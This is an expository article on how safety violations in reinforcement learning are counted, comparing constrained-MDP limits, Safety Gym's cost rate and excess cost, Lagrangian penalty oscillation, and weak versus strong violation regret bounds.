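# Safety violations during training and at deployment: how they are measured and why counts can mislead

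## What counts as a safety violation, and when it is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain states and actions while it seeks reward, such as striking a person or overheating a battery. A safety violation occurs when the agent enters one of these states or takes one of these actions.

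Researchers count violations to decide which learning methods are safer. They have to choose what counts as one violation, and whether to count violations while the agent is learning or only after it has finished. These choices can determine which of two methods looks safer, even when the counts come from the same few episodes.

### Trial and error

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and moves to a new state. The odds of each new state depend only on the present state and action. The agent normally doesn't know these odds and has to find them out by acting. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many methods discount later rewards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning*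 (2024) gives the example of a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Training repeatedly changes the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over all the possible random outcomes.

An agent that always took the action it currently rates best would never find out whether another was better, so it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't seem ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. One common method, epsilon-greedy, occasionally picks a random action. In an Atari game, the worst that can happen is a lost life. But a robot helicopter that tries a random action near the ground may crash, and an office-cleaning robot that experiments with mopping may push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. More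 sophisticated exploration isn't necessarily safer. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that sticks to one bad plan for a long time could do more damage than one that acts at random.

An agent can cause harm well before training ends, even if it eventually behaves well, because it often learns that an action is dangerous by taking it.

How much violations during training matter depends on where the training happens. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) noted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most of the field's successes came from simulators, where a crash has no real consequences. They expected that tasks involving people would be too hard to simulate well, which would push training into the real world. A violation in a simulator matters as evidence of what the same method would do if it learned on real machinery.

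### Costs and limits

Ray and colleagues find two faults with the obvious way to teach an agent caution, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it does something dangerous. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not address safety during training.

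They prefer to keep safety and performance apart, in a constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, the environment gives a cost *c* at each step, in the simplest case 1 if the step was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The designer picks a limit *d*. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

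The episode cost is the sum of costs over one episode. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episode cost is at most *d*.

With costs of 0 or 1 and *d* = 25, the agent can average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still satisfy the constraint. "Violation" can therefore mean either an unsafe step or a breach of the limit. An episode with 20 unsafe steps contains 20 violations in the first sense and none in the second.

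The cost function also determines which events can be counted as violations. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks published by Ray and colleagues, includes a navigation task with a vase in the room and no cost for hitting it, so an agent can hit the vase repeatedly without recording a violation. Critics of constrained learning argue that the designer still has to specify what is unsafe, which only moves the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with reward functions, and that a rule such as not striking humans carries over from one task to the next. That would make good cost functions easier to obtain, but the count would still miss any hazard that nobody had listed.

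An average is also a rather weak promise. Suppose one policy takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode. A second policy has 99 clean episodes out of 100 and takes 100 unsafe steps in the remaining one. Both have an expected episode cost of 1, and a constrained Markov decision process treats them as equally safe. Researchers who find this unsatisfactory have put the limit on something else. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations, and other work adds more. Three alternatives to the average matter most for counting:

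- **Every step.** The cost of each single step must stay at or below a threshold, with certainty. If the threshold is 0, both policies fail.
- **The probability of a violation.** The chance that an episode contains any unsafe state must stay below some small δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same condition from the other side: the agent stays in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 5%, the policy with the rare disaster passes, since its figure is 1%. The steady policy fails with 100%.
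- **The worst share of outcomes.** Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, say the worst 1%. Here the steady policy scores 1 and the other scores 100, so a limit of 25 passes the steady policy and fails the one with the disaster.

The last two limits lead to opposite judgments of the same two policies, so a designer who chooses between the limits is also choosing which kind of harm to give more weight.

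Some of these limits imply others. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never be larger than the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

A designer who keeps the expected number of violations to at most 0.05 therefore also keeps the probability of any violation to at most 0.05. This is useful because, as Wachi and colleagues remark, the probability limit is quite hard to work with directly. But the limit on the expected number is stricter. The policy with the rare disaster has a violation probability of 0.01 and an expected count of 1, so it meets the probability limit but exceeds the limit on the expected number by a factor of 20.

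A limit on total cost can also be rewritten as a limit on each step, if it must hold in every episode and not just on average. For example, the agent starts with a budget of 25, each cost is subtracted as it arises, and no step's cost may exceed what remains. Wachi and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. They add that limits which must hold with certainty usually bring greater safety and lower reward.

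### Training experience, interim tests and final tests

Each of these limits applies to a single policy. Training produces a long series of policies, π₀, π₁ and so on, each with its own expected cost. The last policy can satisfy a limit that every earlier one broke. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained Markov decision process does not by itself provide a way to assess safety during exploration.

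Wachi and colleagues separate learning methods that aim for safety once training has converged from those that also try to guarantee it during training, and find that the second group typically relies on per-step limits. Their table lists no formal safety guarantee in either phase for constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, two of the best-known methods. PPO-Lagrangian is a Lagrangian method, which means it penalises cost with a weight that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. *ProSh* (2025) likewise concludes that Lagrangian methods in general can approach a safe policy but do not guarantee safety during training or in the final policy. Where a method has no guarantee, its safety has to be measured, and the measurements come from three sources.

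The most direct record of safety violations covers every step the agent took during training, including exploratory actions. If the agent learns on a real robot, this record includes all the damage done during training. Ray and colleagues want any measure of safe exploration to cover the whole of training, and they propose the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps.

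Researchers also pause training at intervals to run test episodes with the current policy. *SmoothRL* (2026) tests the starting policy and then checkpoints after 150, 200 and 250 training episodes, though it measures task success rather than safety. Such tests show clearly how particular policies behave, but they miss the ones in between, such as a policy that became dangerous at episode 160 and recovered by episode 190. Testing on real hardware also carries risk, since the robot can crash during a test, whether or not the crash is counted as a training violation.

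Violations can also be counted in test episodes of the final policy, which are the usual basis for claims about deployment. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) examined this practice for Atari game scores. An agent could explore and play badly throughout training, then switch to its best behaviour for the test and score highly. They recommended reporting average performance over the most recent training episodes (100 in their own benchmark), both at the end of training and at several earlier points. A final test of game scores hides how slowly or erratically an agent learned. The problem is more serious for safety, because a final test doesn't count anything the agent broke while learning.

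Machado and colleagues also warn that researchers often test every checkpoint and report the best score, which is biased upwards unless they test that checkpoint afresh. The lowest violation count among many checkpoints must be biased downwards for the same reason. They add that researchers often leave some random actions on during test episodes, because this tends to raise scores in Atari games. Such a test measures the policy plus noise that may not be present in deployment.

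*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a short project summary, proposes separate sets of measures for training and testing, on the grounds that each reveals details the other misses.

### From the final test to deployment

Even a careful test of the final policy only estimates what will happen in use, partly because the number of test episodes is limited. A policy that commits a violation in 3% of its episodes has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 test episodes without any violations. The same training method also produces different policies from different random seeds. The 2023 project summary criticizes most published safety benchmarks for giving a mean or a median and ignoring the uncertainty from having only a few runs.

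More episodes and more seeds would shrink that error, but they would not account for a change in conditions. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses sampled episodes to estimate how often a policy keeps to its constraints, but cautions that the states an agent meets in deployment may differ from those it met in training. Ten years earlier, Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and might do a lot of damage in an office.

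In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured this in a simulator of diabetes care, where the agent recommended insulin doses and meals. They trained policies with eight safe-learning methods, each using one simulated patient per age group and type of diabetes, and then tested the policies on nine other patients who differed in traits such as insulin sensitivity. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and evaluation episodes lasted seven. They judged safety by the share of time that blood sugar stayed within the target range, with a goal of more than 80%, and by a risk index, with a goal of less than 5.

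Seven of the eight methods met both targets on the training patient, but none did on the unseen patients. With constrained policy optimisation, time in range fell from 87.28% to 76.73% and the risk index rose from 4.09 to 5.72. Only PCPO did not decline, and its time in range was below 40% on both groups, so it had little room to fall. The ranking also changed. CUP had the lowest risk index on the training patient, at 3.27, but constrained policy optimisation had the lowest on the unseen patients. The difference on the unseen patients is small compared with the variation between runs, so it does not prove that one method generalises better, though it does suggest that the method that performs best in training may not perform best on new patients.

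The experiment was done in simulation, and it is a hard test, since few developers would choose to train a medical system on one patient. Kwon and colleagues did so to mimic the scarcity of patient data. Still, all seven methods would have passed a final test on the patient they had trained on.

According to *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard constraint types all assume that the constraint stays valid after deployment, but a designer may have left something out or the world may have changed. A deployed system can then be unsafe even if it never violates the constraint.

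### Five episodes, two verdicts

Suppose the limit is *d* = 25 and two methods each produce five episodes. Method A's episodes have costs of 0, 0, 60, 0 and 0, while Method B's all have a cost of 30. Excess cost is the part of an episode's cost above the limit, or zero if the episode is within the limit. A's third episode therefore contributes 60 − 25 = 35, and each of B's episodes contributes 30 − 25 = 5.

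| Measure | Method A | Method B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 60 | 150 | A |
| Mean episode cost (limit 25) | 12, within the limit | 30, over the limit | A |
| Episodes over the limit | 1 in 5 | 5 in 5 | A |
| Total excess cost | 35 | 25 | B |
| Worst episode | 60 | 30 | B |

Each row is a sensible measure, and the right one to use depends on how harm occurs. If harm builds up evenly with every unsafe step, as wear on a machine might, the total matters most and A is much safer. If people can tolerate a small excess over the limit but not a large one, as with heat or a toxic dose, B's five small breaches may be preferable to A's single large one. A standard constrained Markov decision process limits only the mean, so it accepts A and rejects B.

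Which agent looks safer also depends on the chosen limit, *d*, even if neither agent's behaviour changes. For limits up to 30, A's excess is 60 − *d* and B's is 5 × (30 − *d*), and the two are equal at *d* = 22.5. If the limit is lowered from 25 to 20, the excess becomes 40 for A and 50 for B, so A looks safer. If it is raised to 30, B has no excess and no episodes over the limit, while A still has one episode over it.

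The meaning of these counts also depends on where the five episodes came from. If they are consecutive training episodes, the agent may have learned from A's 60, and the two clean episodes after it are mildly encouraging. If they are test episodes of a fixed policy, their order doesn't matter, and the 60 is a sample of what the policy will keep doing. Five episodes are too few to estimate how often this will happen, since one bad episode in five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

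### What a count has to specify

A violation count means little without a stated unit, such as unsafe steps or episodes over the limit. The rules of the environment can distort either count. For example, if an episode ends at the first crash, even a reckless agent can crash only once per episode, and a count per step will look quite different from a count per episode.

Anyone reporting a count should also state the period it covers, such as the whole of training, the last hundred episodes of training, a test, or a year of use. Even comparing methods after "the same amount of training" can mislead if training is measured in episodes. Machado and colleagues noticed that better agents have longer episodes in many Atari games, so two methods stopped after the same number of episodes may have taken very different numbers of steps, and so had different numbers of opportunities to do harm.

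The meaning of a violation count also depends on which safeguards were active and whether the policy was still changing and exploring, a checkpoint, or the version that people will use. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter programmed to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. With the override on, the helicopter might never crash, even if the learned policy dives at the ground every few minutes. Only a count of the overrides, or a test with the override off, would reveal the dives.

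## Safety Gym: three measures for one training run

Before 2019, papers on safe reinforcement learning used different tasks and measured violations in different ways, which made it hard to say which method was safer. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, describe two common practices. Some researchers plotted the average episode cost over training and preferred the method whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Achiam had compared methods this way in 2017, when he and others introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Other researchers counted how many times the agent entered an unsafe state during the whole of training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei preferred counting. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, came with a set of standard tasks and three measures to take from every training run.

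### Robots, hazards and costs

In each Safety Gym task, a simulated robot in a cluttered space must reach a series of goal positions, press whichever button is highlighted, or push a box into a target zone. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The obstacles include danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons that the robot shouldn't press, and moving objects called gremlins.

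The three robots and three tasks make nine combinations, each with three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no hazards and lets researchers check that the robot can learn the task. Level 1 has some hazards and level 2 has many, and together these two levels give 18 environments for comparing safe-learning methods. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the agent can't just memorise one safe route.

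Each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, so a robot that touches a pillar while standing in a danger zone incurs a cost of only 1, and a light brush gets the same cost as a hard collision. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a reckless agent can't keep its count low by crashing early to end the episode. Ray and colleagues set the limit *d* at 25, which lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

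### Two measures of the policy and one of the training

Two of the measures, average return ($J_r$) and average episode cost ($J_c$), describe the policy at the end of training. $J_c$ should be at most *d*. The third, the cost rate ($\rho_c$), is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. If each step's cost is 0 or 1, $\rho_c$ is the share of training steps that were unsafe.

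Ray and colleagues value the cost rate most because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events happened. They base it on the agent's actual experience rather than separate tests, which can miss a lot if the agent acts differently in them. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that draws its actions at random from a bell curve during training but uses the curve's mean during evaluation. Testing that policy leaves out any damage caused by the random draws.

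The cost rate also converts easily into the units of the limit. Suppose training consists of *K* episodes of *T* steps each, with a total cost of *C*. The cost rate is *C*/(*KT*). The average episode cost over training is *C*/*K*, which is the cost rate multiplied by *T*. The average training episode therefore stays within the limit if

$$\rho_c\, T \le d$$

With 1,000 steps per episode and *d* = 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so they could take 250,000 unsafe steps and stay within this limit. Doggo trained for 100 million steps and could take 2.5 million unsafe steps.

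Because the condition concerns an average, an agent can meet it despite very high costs early in training. Suppose an agent has a cost of 200 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and a cost of 5 in each of the other 9,000. Its total cost is 245,000 and its cost rate is 0.0245, so it passes, even though its episode cost was eight times the limit for the first tenth of training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set a stricter ideal, in which every policy during training has an expected episode cost of at most *d*. This agent would fail that standard from its first policy.

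### Why a rate?

Ray and colleagues call their choice of the cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They prefer it to total cost because a rate is more intuitive and allows informative comparisons between runs of different lengths. The two measures rank runs of equal length the same way, since each total is divided by the same number.

A cost rate can mislead when runs differ in length, because later safe steps dilute early unsafe ones. An agent that takes 1,000 unsafe steps early in training and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.01 after 100,000 steps. After a million steps, its rate is 0.001, although it has done the same amount of damage. Ray and colleagues admit that a much longer run could "average away" its bad early behaviour.

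Dilution can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a fast learner masters a task in 1 million steps with a cost rate of 0.01, and a slow learner needs 10 million steps with a cost rate of 0.002. The slow learner's rate is five times lower, but it takes 20,000 unsafe steps while the fast learner takes 10,000. If each unsafe step causes damage, the fast learner is the better choice. Training lengths do differ this much in practice. Zhan and colleagues trained their method for 1 million steps on most tasks and compared its final results with older methods trained for 10 million. They compared cost rates only with two methods trained for as long as theirs, which avoids the problem.

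Ray and colleagues argue against excess cost for a different reason. They reason that equal sums of costs usually carry equal risk, so a measure should include all costs, not just the part above the limit. Two agents with steady episode costs of 5 and 25 both have zero excess, even though the second does five times as many unsafe things.

This is slightly at odds with the Safety Gym paper's reason for having a limit, which is that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. If 25 is such a point, the difference between 5 and 25 hardly matters and excess cost is the better measure. If 25 was chosen just to make the benchmark suitably hard, every cost should count. 25 seems more like a convenient number in Safety Gym, since the 26th contact with a simulated vase is no worse than the 25th. The case for excess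 cost would be stronger on a real machine with a known tolerance.

### Steady and unsteady runs

Ray and colleagues also concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the unstable one is clearly worse. For example, an agent that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has a cost rate of 0.025, and so does an agent with a cost of 25 in every episode. Excess cost would distinguish them, because the first agent exceeds the limit by 25 in every other episode and the second never exceeds it.

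This weakness matters because Lagrangian methods are prone to such swings. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, illustrates the adjustable penalty with a fine that a self-driving car pays for each collision. Stooke and colleagues explain why a standard Lagrangian method overshoots. In the car example, the fine rises as long as collisions exceed the acceptable rate, so it is highest just as they fall to that rate. The high fine then drives collisions well below that rate, the fine shrinks, and collisions climb again.

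Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillate throughout training in a task where Doggo presses buttons, with a cost limit of 200. They damped the swings by making the penalty depend on the current excess over the limit and the cost's rate of change, as well as the accumulated excess. This is PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control, a long-established engineering method. Smoothing the cost this way might barely change the cost rate if the peaks and troughs average out, but it would greatly reduce the number of episodes over the limit.

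### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five methods. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that ignore the cost, and each has a Lagrangian version that penalises it. CPO is a version of TRPO that recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update and is meant to keep the cost within the limit throughout training. They tuned the methods by hand and ran each with three seeds per environment.

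To average over environments of different difficulty, they divided each result by PPO's. A return of 0.5 means half of PPO's return. The violation is the final policy's excess cost as a fraction of PPO's excess cost, with 0 for any policy within the limit. The cost rate in the table is likewise a fraction of PPO's, so it can't be compared with the threshold of 0.025. The averages over all 18 environments, from the lowest violation to the highest, were:

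| Method | Violation | Return | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |

If PPO's final policy had an episode cost of 100 in an environment, which is 75 over the limit, a violation of 0.593 would mean an episode cost of about 69, and a violation of 0.026 would mean about 27.

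Ray and colleagues propose two rules for ranking agents. Any agent that exceeds the limit ranks below any agent that meets it, whatever their returns. When two agents meet the limit and have trained for the same number of steps, one dominates the other if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. When they apply these rules to averages over many environments, they accept a violation that is "within noise of zero".

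CPO's return is 78% of PPO's and more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but CPO ranks below both because its violation is far from zero. TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate, so neither dominates the other.

That stalemate depends on which environments go into the average. Ray and colleagues recommend six environments to researchers with little computing power. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian has a return of 0.565 against 0.38 for PPO-Lagrangian, and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. It therefore dominates, but only because its cost rate is 0.001 lower. With three seeds per environment, that difference is not meaningful, and one more seed could easily restore the stalemate.

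CPO's poor performance was surprising because its designers had proved that it would nearly satisfy the constraint at every update, and it had done better than a Lagrangian method in the 2017 comparison. Ray and colleagues attributed the failure to approximation errors in tasks harder than those CPO had been tested on before. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that he learned the limits of CPO through Safety Gym, and that this led to the work on PID control.

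The rules can also favour agents that achieve very little. On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021. CPO had a return of 0.552 but ranks lower because its violation was 1.065. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) points out that in a later version of these tasks the robot starts each episode in a safe place, so standing still is a perfectly safe policy. A safety ranking can reasonably put a useless robot above a dangerous one, even though nobody would deploy the useless one.

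A more serious problem is that the first rule depends only on the final policy. Suppose two agents each train for 10 million steps. One takes 2 million unsafe steps and ends with an episode cost of 24, while the other takes 270,000 and ends with an episode cost of 27. The first agent ranks higher, despite taking more than seven times as many unsafe steps in training. That may be the right order in a simulator, but if both agents learned on real robots, most people would prefer the second. The rules also don't rank two agents that both exceed the limit, such as CPO and TRPO, even though TRPO's violation is almost twice as large.

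### How strict should the limit be?

If the first rule were applied strictly, both Lagrangian methods would also fail, because their average violations are above zero (0.018 and 0.026). Whether they pass therefore depends on what counts as noise, which Ray and colleagues do not define.

One training batch for Point and Car contains 30 episodes. If individual episode costs have a standard deviation of about 27, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5. With a strict cutoff at the limit of 25, a policy with a true average cost of 22 would then fail in roughly 27% of such measurements, and a policy with a true average of 28 would pass just as often.

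The violation calculation is biased upward because runs below the cost limit of 25 don't offset runs above it. A run that comes out at 30 contributes an excess of 5, while a run that comes out at 20 contributes 0. With the same standard error of 5, a method whose true cost is exactly 25 would show an average excess of about 2. If PPO's excess is 75, that gives a normalised violation of 0.027, almost the same as PPO-Lagrangian's 0.026. The Lagrangian results are therefore compatible with methods whose true cost is exactly at the limit, but no plausible amount of noise would explain CPO's 0.593.

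Differences between implementations can matter as much as chance. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an updated successor to Safety Gym, compared its own code for several methods with earlier versions. On the easier of the two tasks in which Point has to reach goals among hazards, its PPO-Lagrangian ended with 1.50 times the permitted cost and OpenAI's version with 0.77 times, which are episode costs of about 37 and 19 for nominally the same method. Its TRPO-Lagrangian had 1.01 times the permitted cost on a running task, an episode cost of 25.25, which also counts as a breach under a strict cutoff.

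The origin of the limit also matters. Stooke and colleagues note that practical settings often tolerate some violation in exchange for performance, for example because the limit already includes a safety margin. In that case, a cost of 26 might be harmless. But if the limit marks the point where a part fails, even a measured cost of 24 is worrying, because the true average could be higher.

A strict cutoff is therefore reasonable for large violations like CPO's, but not for average costs close to the limit. A fairer rule would be to report an uncertainty range with the average cost and draw no conclusion if the range includes the limit. Where exceeding the limit would be dangerous, the designer could call a method safe only if the whole range is below it.

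### What later benchmarks kept

Ji and colleagues added new robots to Safety-Gymnasium, along with tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. Their results tables give each method's return relative to PPO's and its final episode cost relative to the limit of 25, but no cost rate. For training, they chart episode costs sorted into bands such as "Strongly Unsafe" and "Strongly Safe". The chart shows swings that a cost rate would hide. PPO-Lagrangian fell into both extreme bands more often than CPO did, and a version with PID control was strongly unsafe less often than plain PPO-Lagrangian. But these shares don't show how many unsafe steps the agent took in total.

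Their results also complicate the 2019 finding that CPO ranked low. Of 20 navigation tasks, CPO finished over the limit in 12, TRPO-Lagrangian in at least 12, and PPO-Lagrangian in 6. In six speed-limit tasks, CPO always finished within the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in two and PPO-Lagrangian in one. The tasks and the code both differ from those of 2019, so this doesn't show that the original result was wrong, but it does suggest that CPO's low rank depends on the tasks and the implementation.

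Other work from 2023 stayed closer to the original protocol. Huang and colleagues report all three measures, taking return and episode cost from 10 test episodes in which the agent doesn't learn, and the cost rate from training alone. Zhan and colleagues call the cost rate "cost regret" and use it to measure safety in training, while they use episode cost to measure safety in evaluation. Their method had a lower episode cost than the two closest competing methods in all six tasks, but it did not have the lowest cost regret in one of them, the harder version of Point's goal task.

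Papers from 2025 and 2026 use more varied measures. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) averages the cost of violations over 100 test episodes, and its three variants score 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) says the best methods are typically judged by expected reward and cost at the end of training, but it prefers two counts over the whole of training: attempts that reach the goal, and attempts that reach it without any violation. These counts show how soon an agent becomes both useful and safe. They don't measure damage, however, because an attempt that ends in a crash without reaching the goal adds to neither count.

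*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of changing tasks, returns to total cost during training and reports it with the average reward over the last 20 episodes of each task. Total cost avoids dilution but makes runs of different lengths harder to compare. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, counts only the cost above the limit and calculates it from evaluations at intervals during training. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up the differences between cost and limit, so episodes below the limit offset those above it.

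These papers still measure safety during training, but their numbers are not interchangeable. Suppose training consists of two episodes of 1,000 steps each, with costs of 50 and 0 and a limit of 25 per episode. The total cost is 50, and the cost rate is 0.025 per step, which is equal to the limit. The excess cost is 25 because the first episode exceeds the limit by that amount. The cumulative violation is 0 if the second episode, which is 25 under the limit, can offset the first.

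## Regret bounds: when safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

A run of two episodes can have a cumulative violation of 0 even when one episode's cost is twice the limit. Sums that allow this are standard in the theory of safe reinforcement learning, where researchers try to prove in advance how much harm a method can do while it learns. Their proofs bound a quantity called regret.

### Two ways to add up violations

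Regret is the reward that an agent loses because it has to learn. Suppose the best policy that respects the cost limit earns 100 per episode, and the agent earns 60, 80 and 95 in its first three episodes. Its regret is 40 + 20 + 5 = 65. Regret normally keeps growing, but theorists call it sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes *K*. The average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. With a regret of √*K*, for example, the average loss is 0.1 after 100 episodes and 0.01 after 10,000. Real bounds multiply √*K* by constants that depend on the size of the task and can be huge, so the growth rate alone isn't enough to work out how large the average loss is.

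The safety counterpart adds up how far each policy is from the limit. Let $J_k$ be the expected episode cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode *k*. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two sums:

$$V_{\text{weak}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_k-d) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{strong}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\;J_k-d)$$

A policy below the limit contributes a negative number to the weak sum and nothing to the strong sum.

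Suppose *d* = 25, and over 100 episodes the policies alternate between expected costs of 35 and 15. The weak sum is 50 × 10 − 50 × 10 = 0, while the strong sum is 50 × 10 = 500. If the pattern continues, the weak sum never rises above 10, but the strong sum grows by an average of 5 per episode. Alternating between 50 and 0 over the same 100 episodes would also give a weak sum of 0, but a strong sum of 1,250. A theorem that bounds only the weak sum therefore can't rule out either pattern, however tight the bound is. Efroni and colleagues call this offsetting "error cancellations" and point out that a bound on the strong sum also bounds the weak sum, but not the other way round.

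Dividing the weak sum by *K* gives the average expected episode cost minus *d*, so safe episodes can also cancel unsafe ones in Safety Gym's cost rate. Even the strong sum can miss violations that the excess cost calculated from actual episodes would include, because it uses expected costs. A policy whose episodes cost 0 or 50 with equal probability has an expected cost of 25 and adds nothing to the strong sum, although half its episodes break the limit.

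### Why the penalty overshoots

The alternating example resembles the swings that Stooke and colleagues saw when they trained Doggo with a Lagrangian method. If λ is the penalty weight, the agent learns from its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each episode λ changes in proportion to the excess:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_k-d)\big)$$

Here η is the step size, and in practice the method must estimate $J_k$. The agent then adjusts its policy to the new λ. Problems arise because λ accumulates past excesses and the policy takes time to respond.

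Suppose the cost stays steady when λ is 1.0, and λ rises by 0.01 for each unit of cost above 25 and falls by 0.01 for each unit below. The next episode's cost falls by 10 for every 0.1 that λ is above 1.0 and rises by 10 for every 0.1 below.

| Episode | Expected cost | λ after the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 35 | 1.0 |
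| 7 | 35 | 1.1 |

In episode 2 the cost is exactly at the limit, but λ is still at its peak, so the cost drops further, to 15. In episode 5 the cost is at the limit again, but λ is too low to keep it there. The cycle repeats every six episodes, and each cycle adds 0 to the weak sum and 20 to the strong sum.

A primal-dual method adjusts the policy and λ together, a step at a time, as in the table. A dual method works out the best policy for the current λ from scratch, and it can oscillate more abruptly. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 35, and a slow route with a reward of 6 and a cost of 15. The best way to meet an average cost limit of 25 is to toss a coin each time, for an average reward of 8. A dual method instead picks the route with the higher penalised score. The scores are 10 − 35λ and 6 − 15λ, which are equal at λ = 0.2, so the robot always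 takes the fast route when λ is below 0.2 and the slow one when it is above. Once λ is near 0.2, the costs alternate between 35 and 15. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.2 but doesn't change these costs.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a policy that maximises the penalised reward may be unsafe even with exactly the right λ. The robot's reward regret also hides the problem, because its reward of 10 in unsafe episodes makes up for its reward of 6 in safe ones, so on average it loses nothing compared with the coin toss.

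The update rule also explains why a proof about the weak sum is relatively easy. Each update raises λ by at least η($J_k$ − *d*). If λ starts at 0, adding up the updates gives

$$V_{\text{weak}}(K)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}$$

Showing that λ doesn't grow too large is therefore enough to bound the weak sum. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use a version of this argument in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. The argument can't bound the strong sum, because an episode at 35 followed by one at 15 returns λ to where it was.

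### Which methods bound which sum

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for an agent that doesn't initially know how its environment behaves. Two of them use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. In one of these, the agent considers every model of the environment that fits its data so far, picks the most favourable, and follows the best policy that meets the limit in that model. The policy can exceed the real limit only through errors in the model, which shrink roughly as 1/√*k* by episode *k*. Summed over *K* episodes, these errors come to about 2√*K*, so the strong sum grows as √*K*.

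The other two algorithms are Lagrangian. Efroni and colleagues proved the same √*K* rate for them, but only for the weak sum, and left open whether such methods could do better. The question mattered because most practical methods are Lagrangian. They avoid linear programming because it needs at least one variable for every combination of state, action and time step. A toy problem with five of each has 125 combinations, but a robot with a camera has far too many to list.

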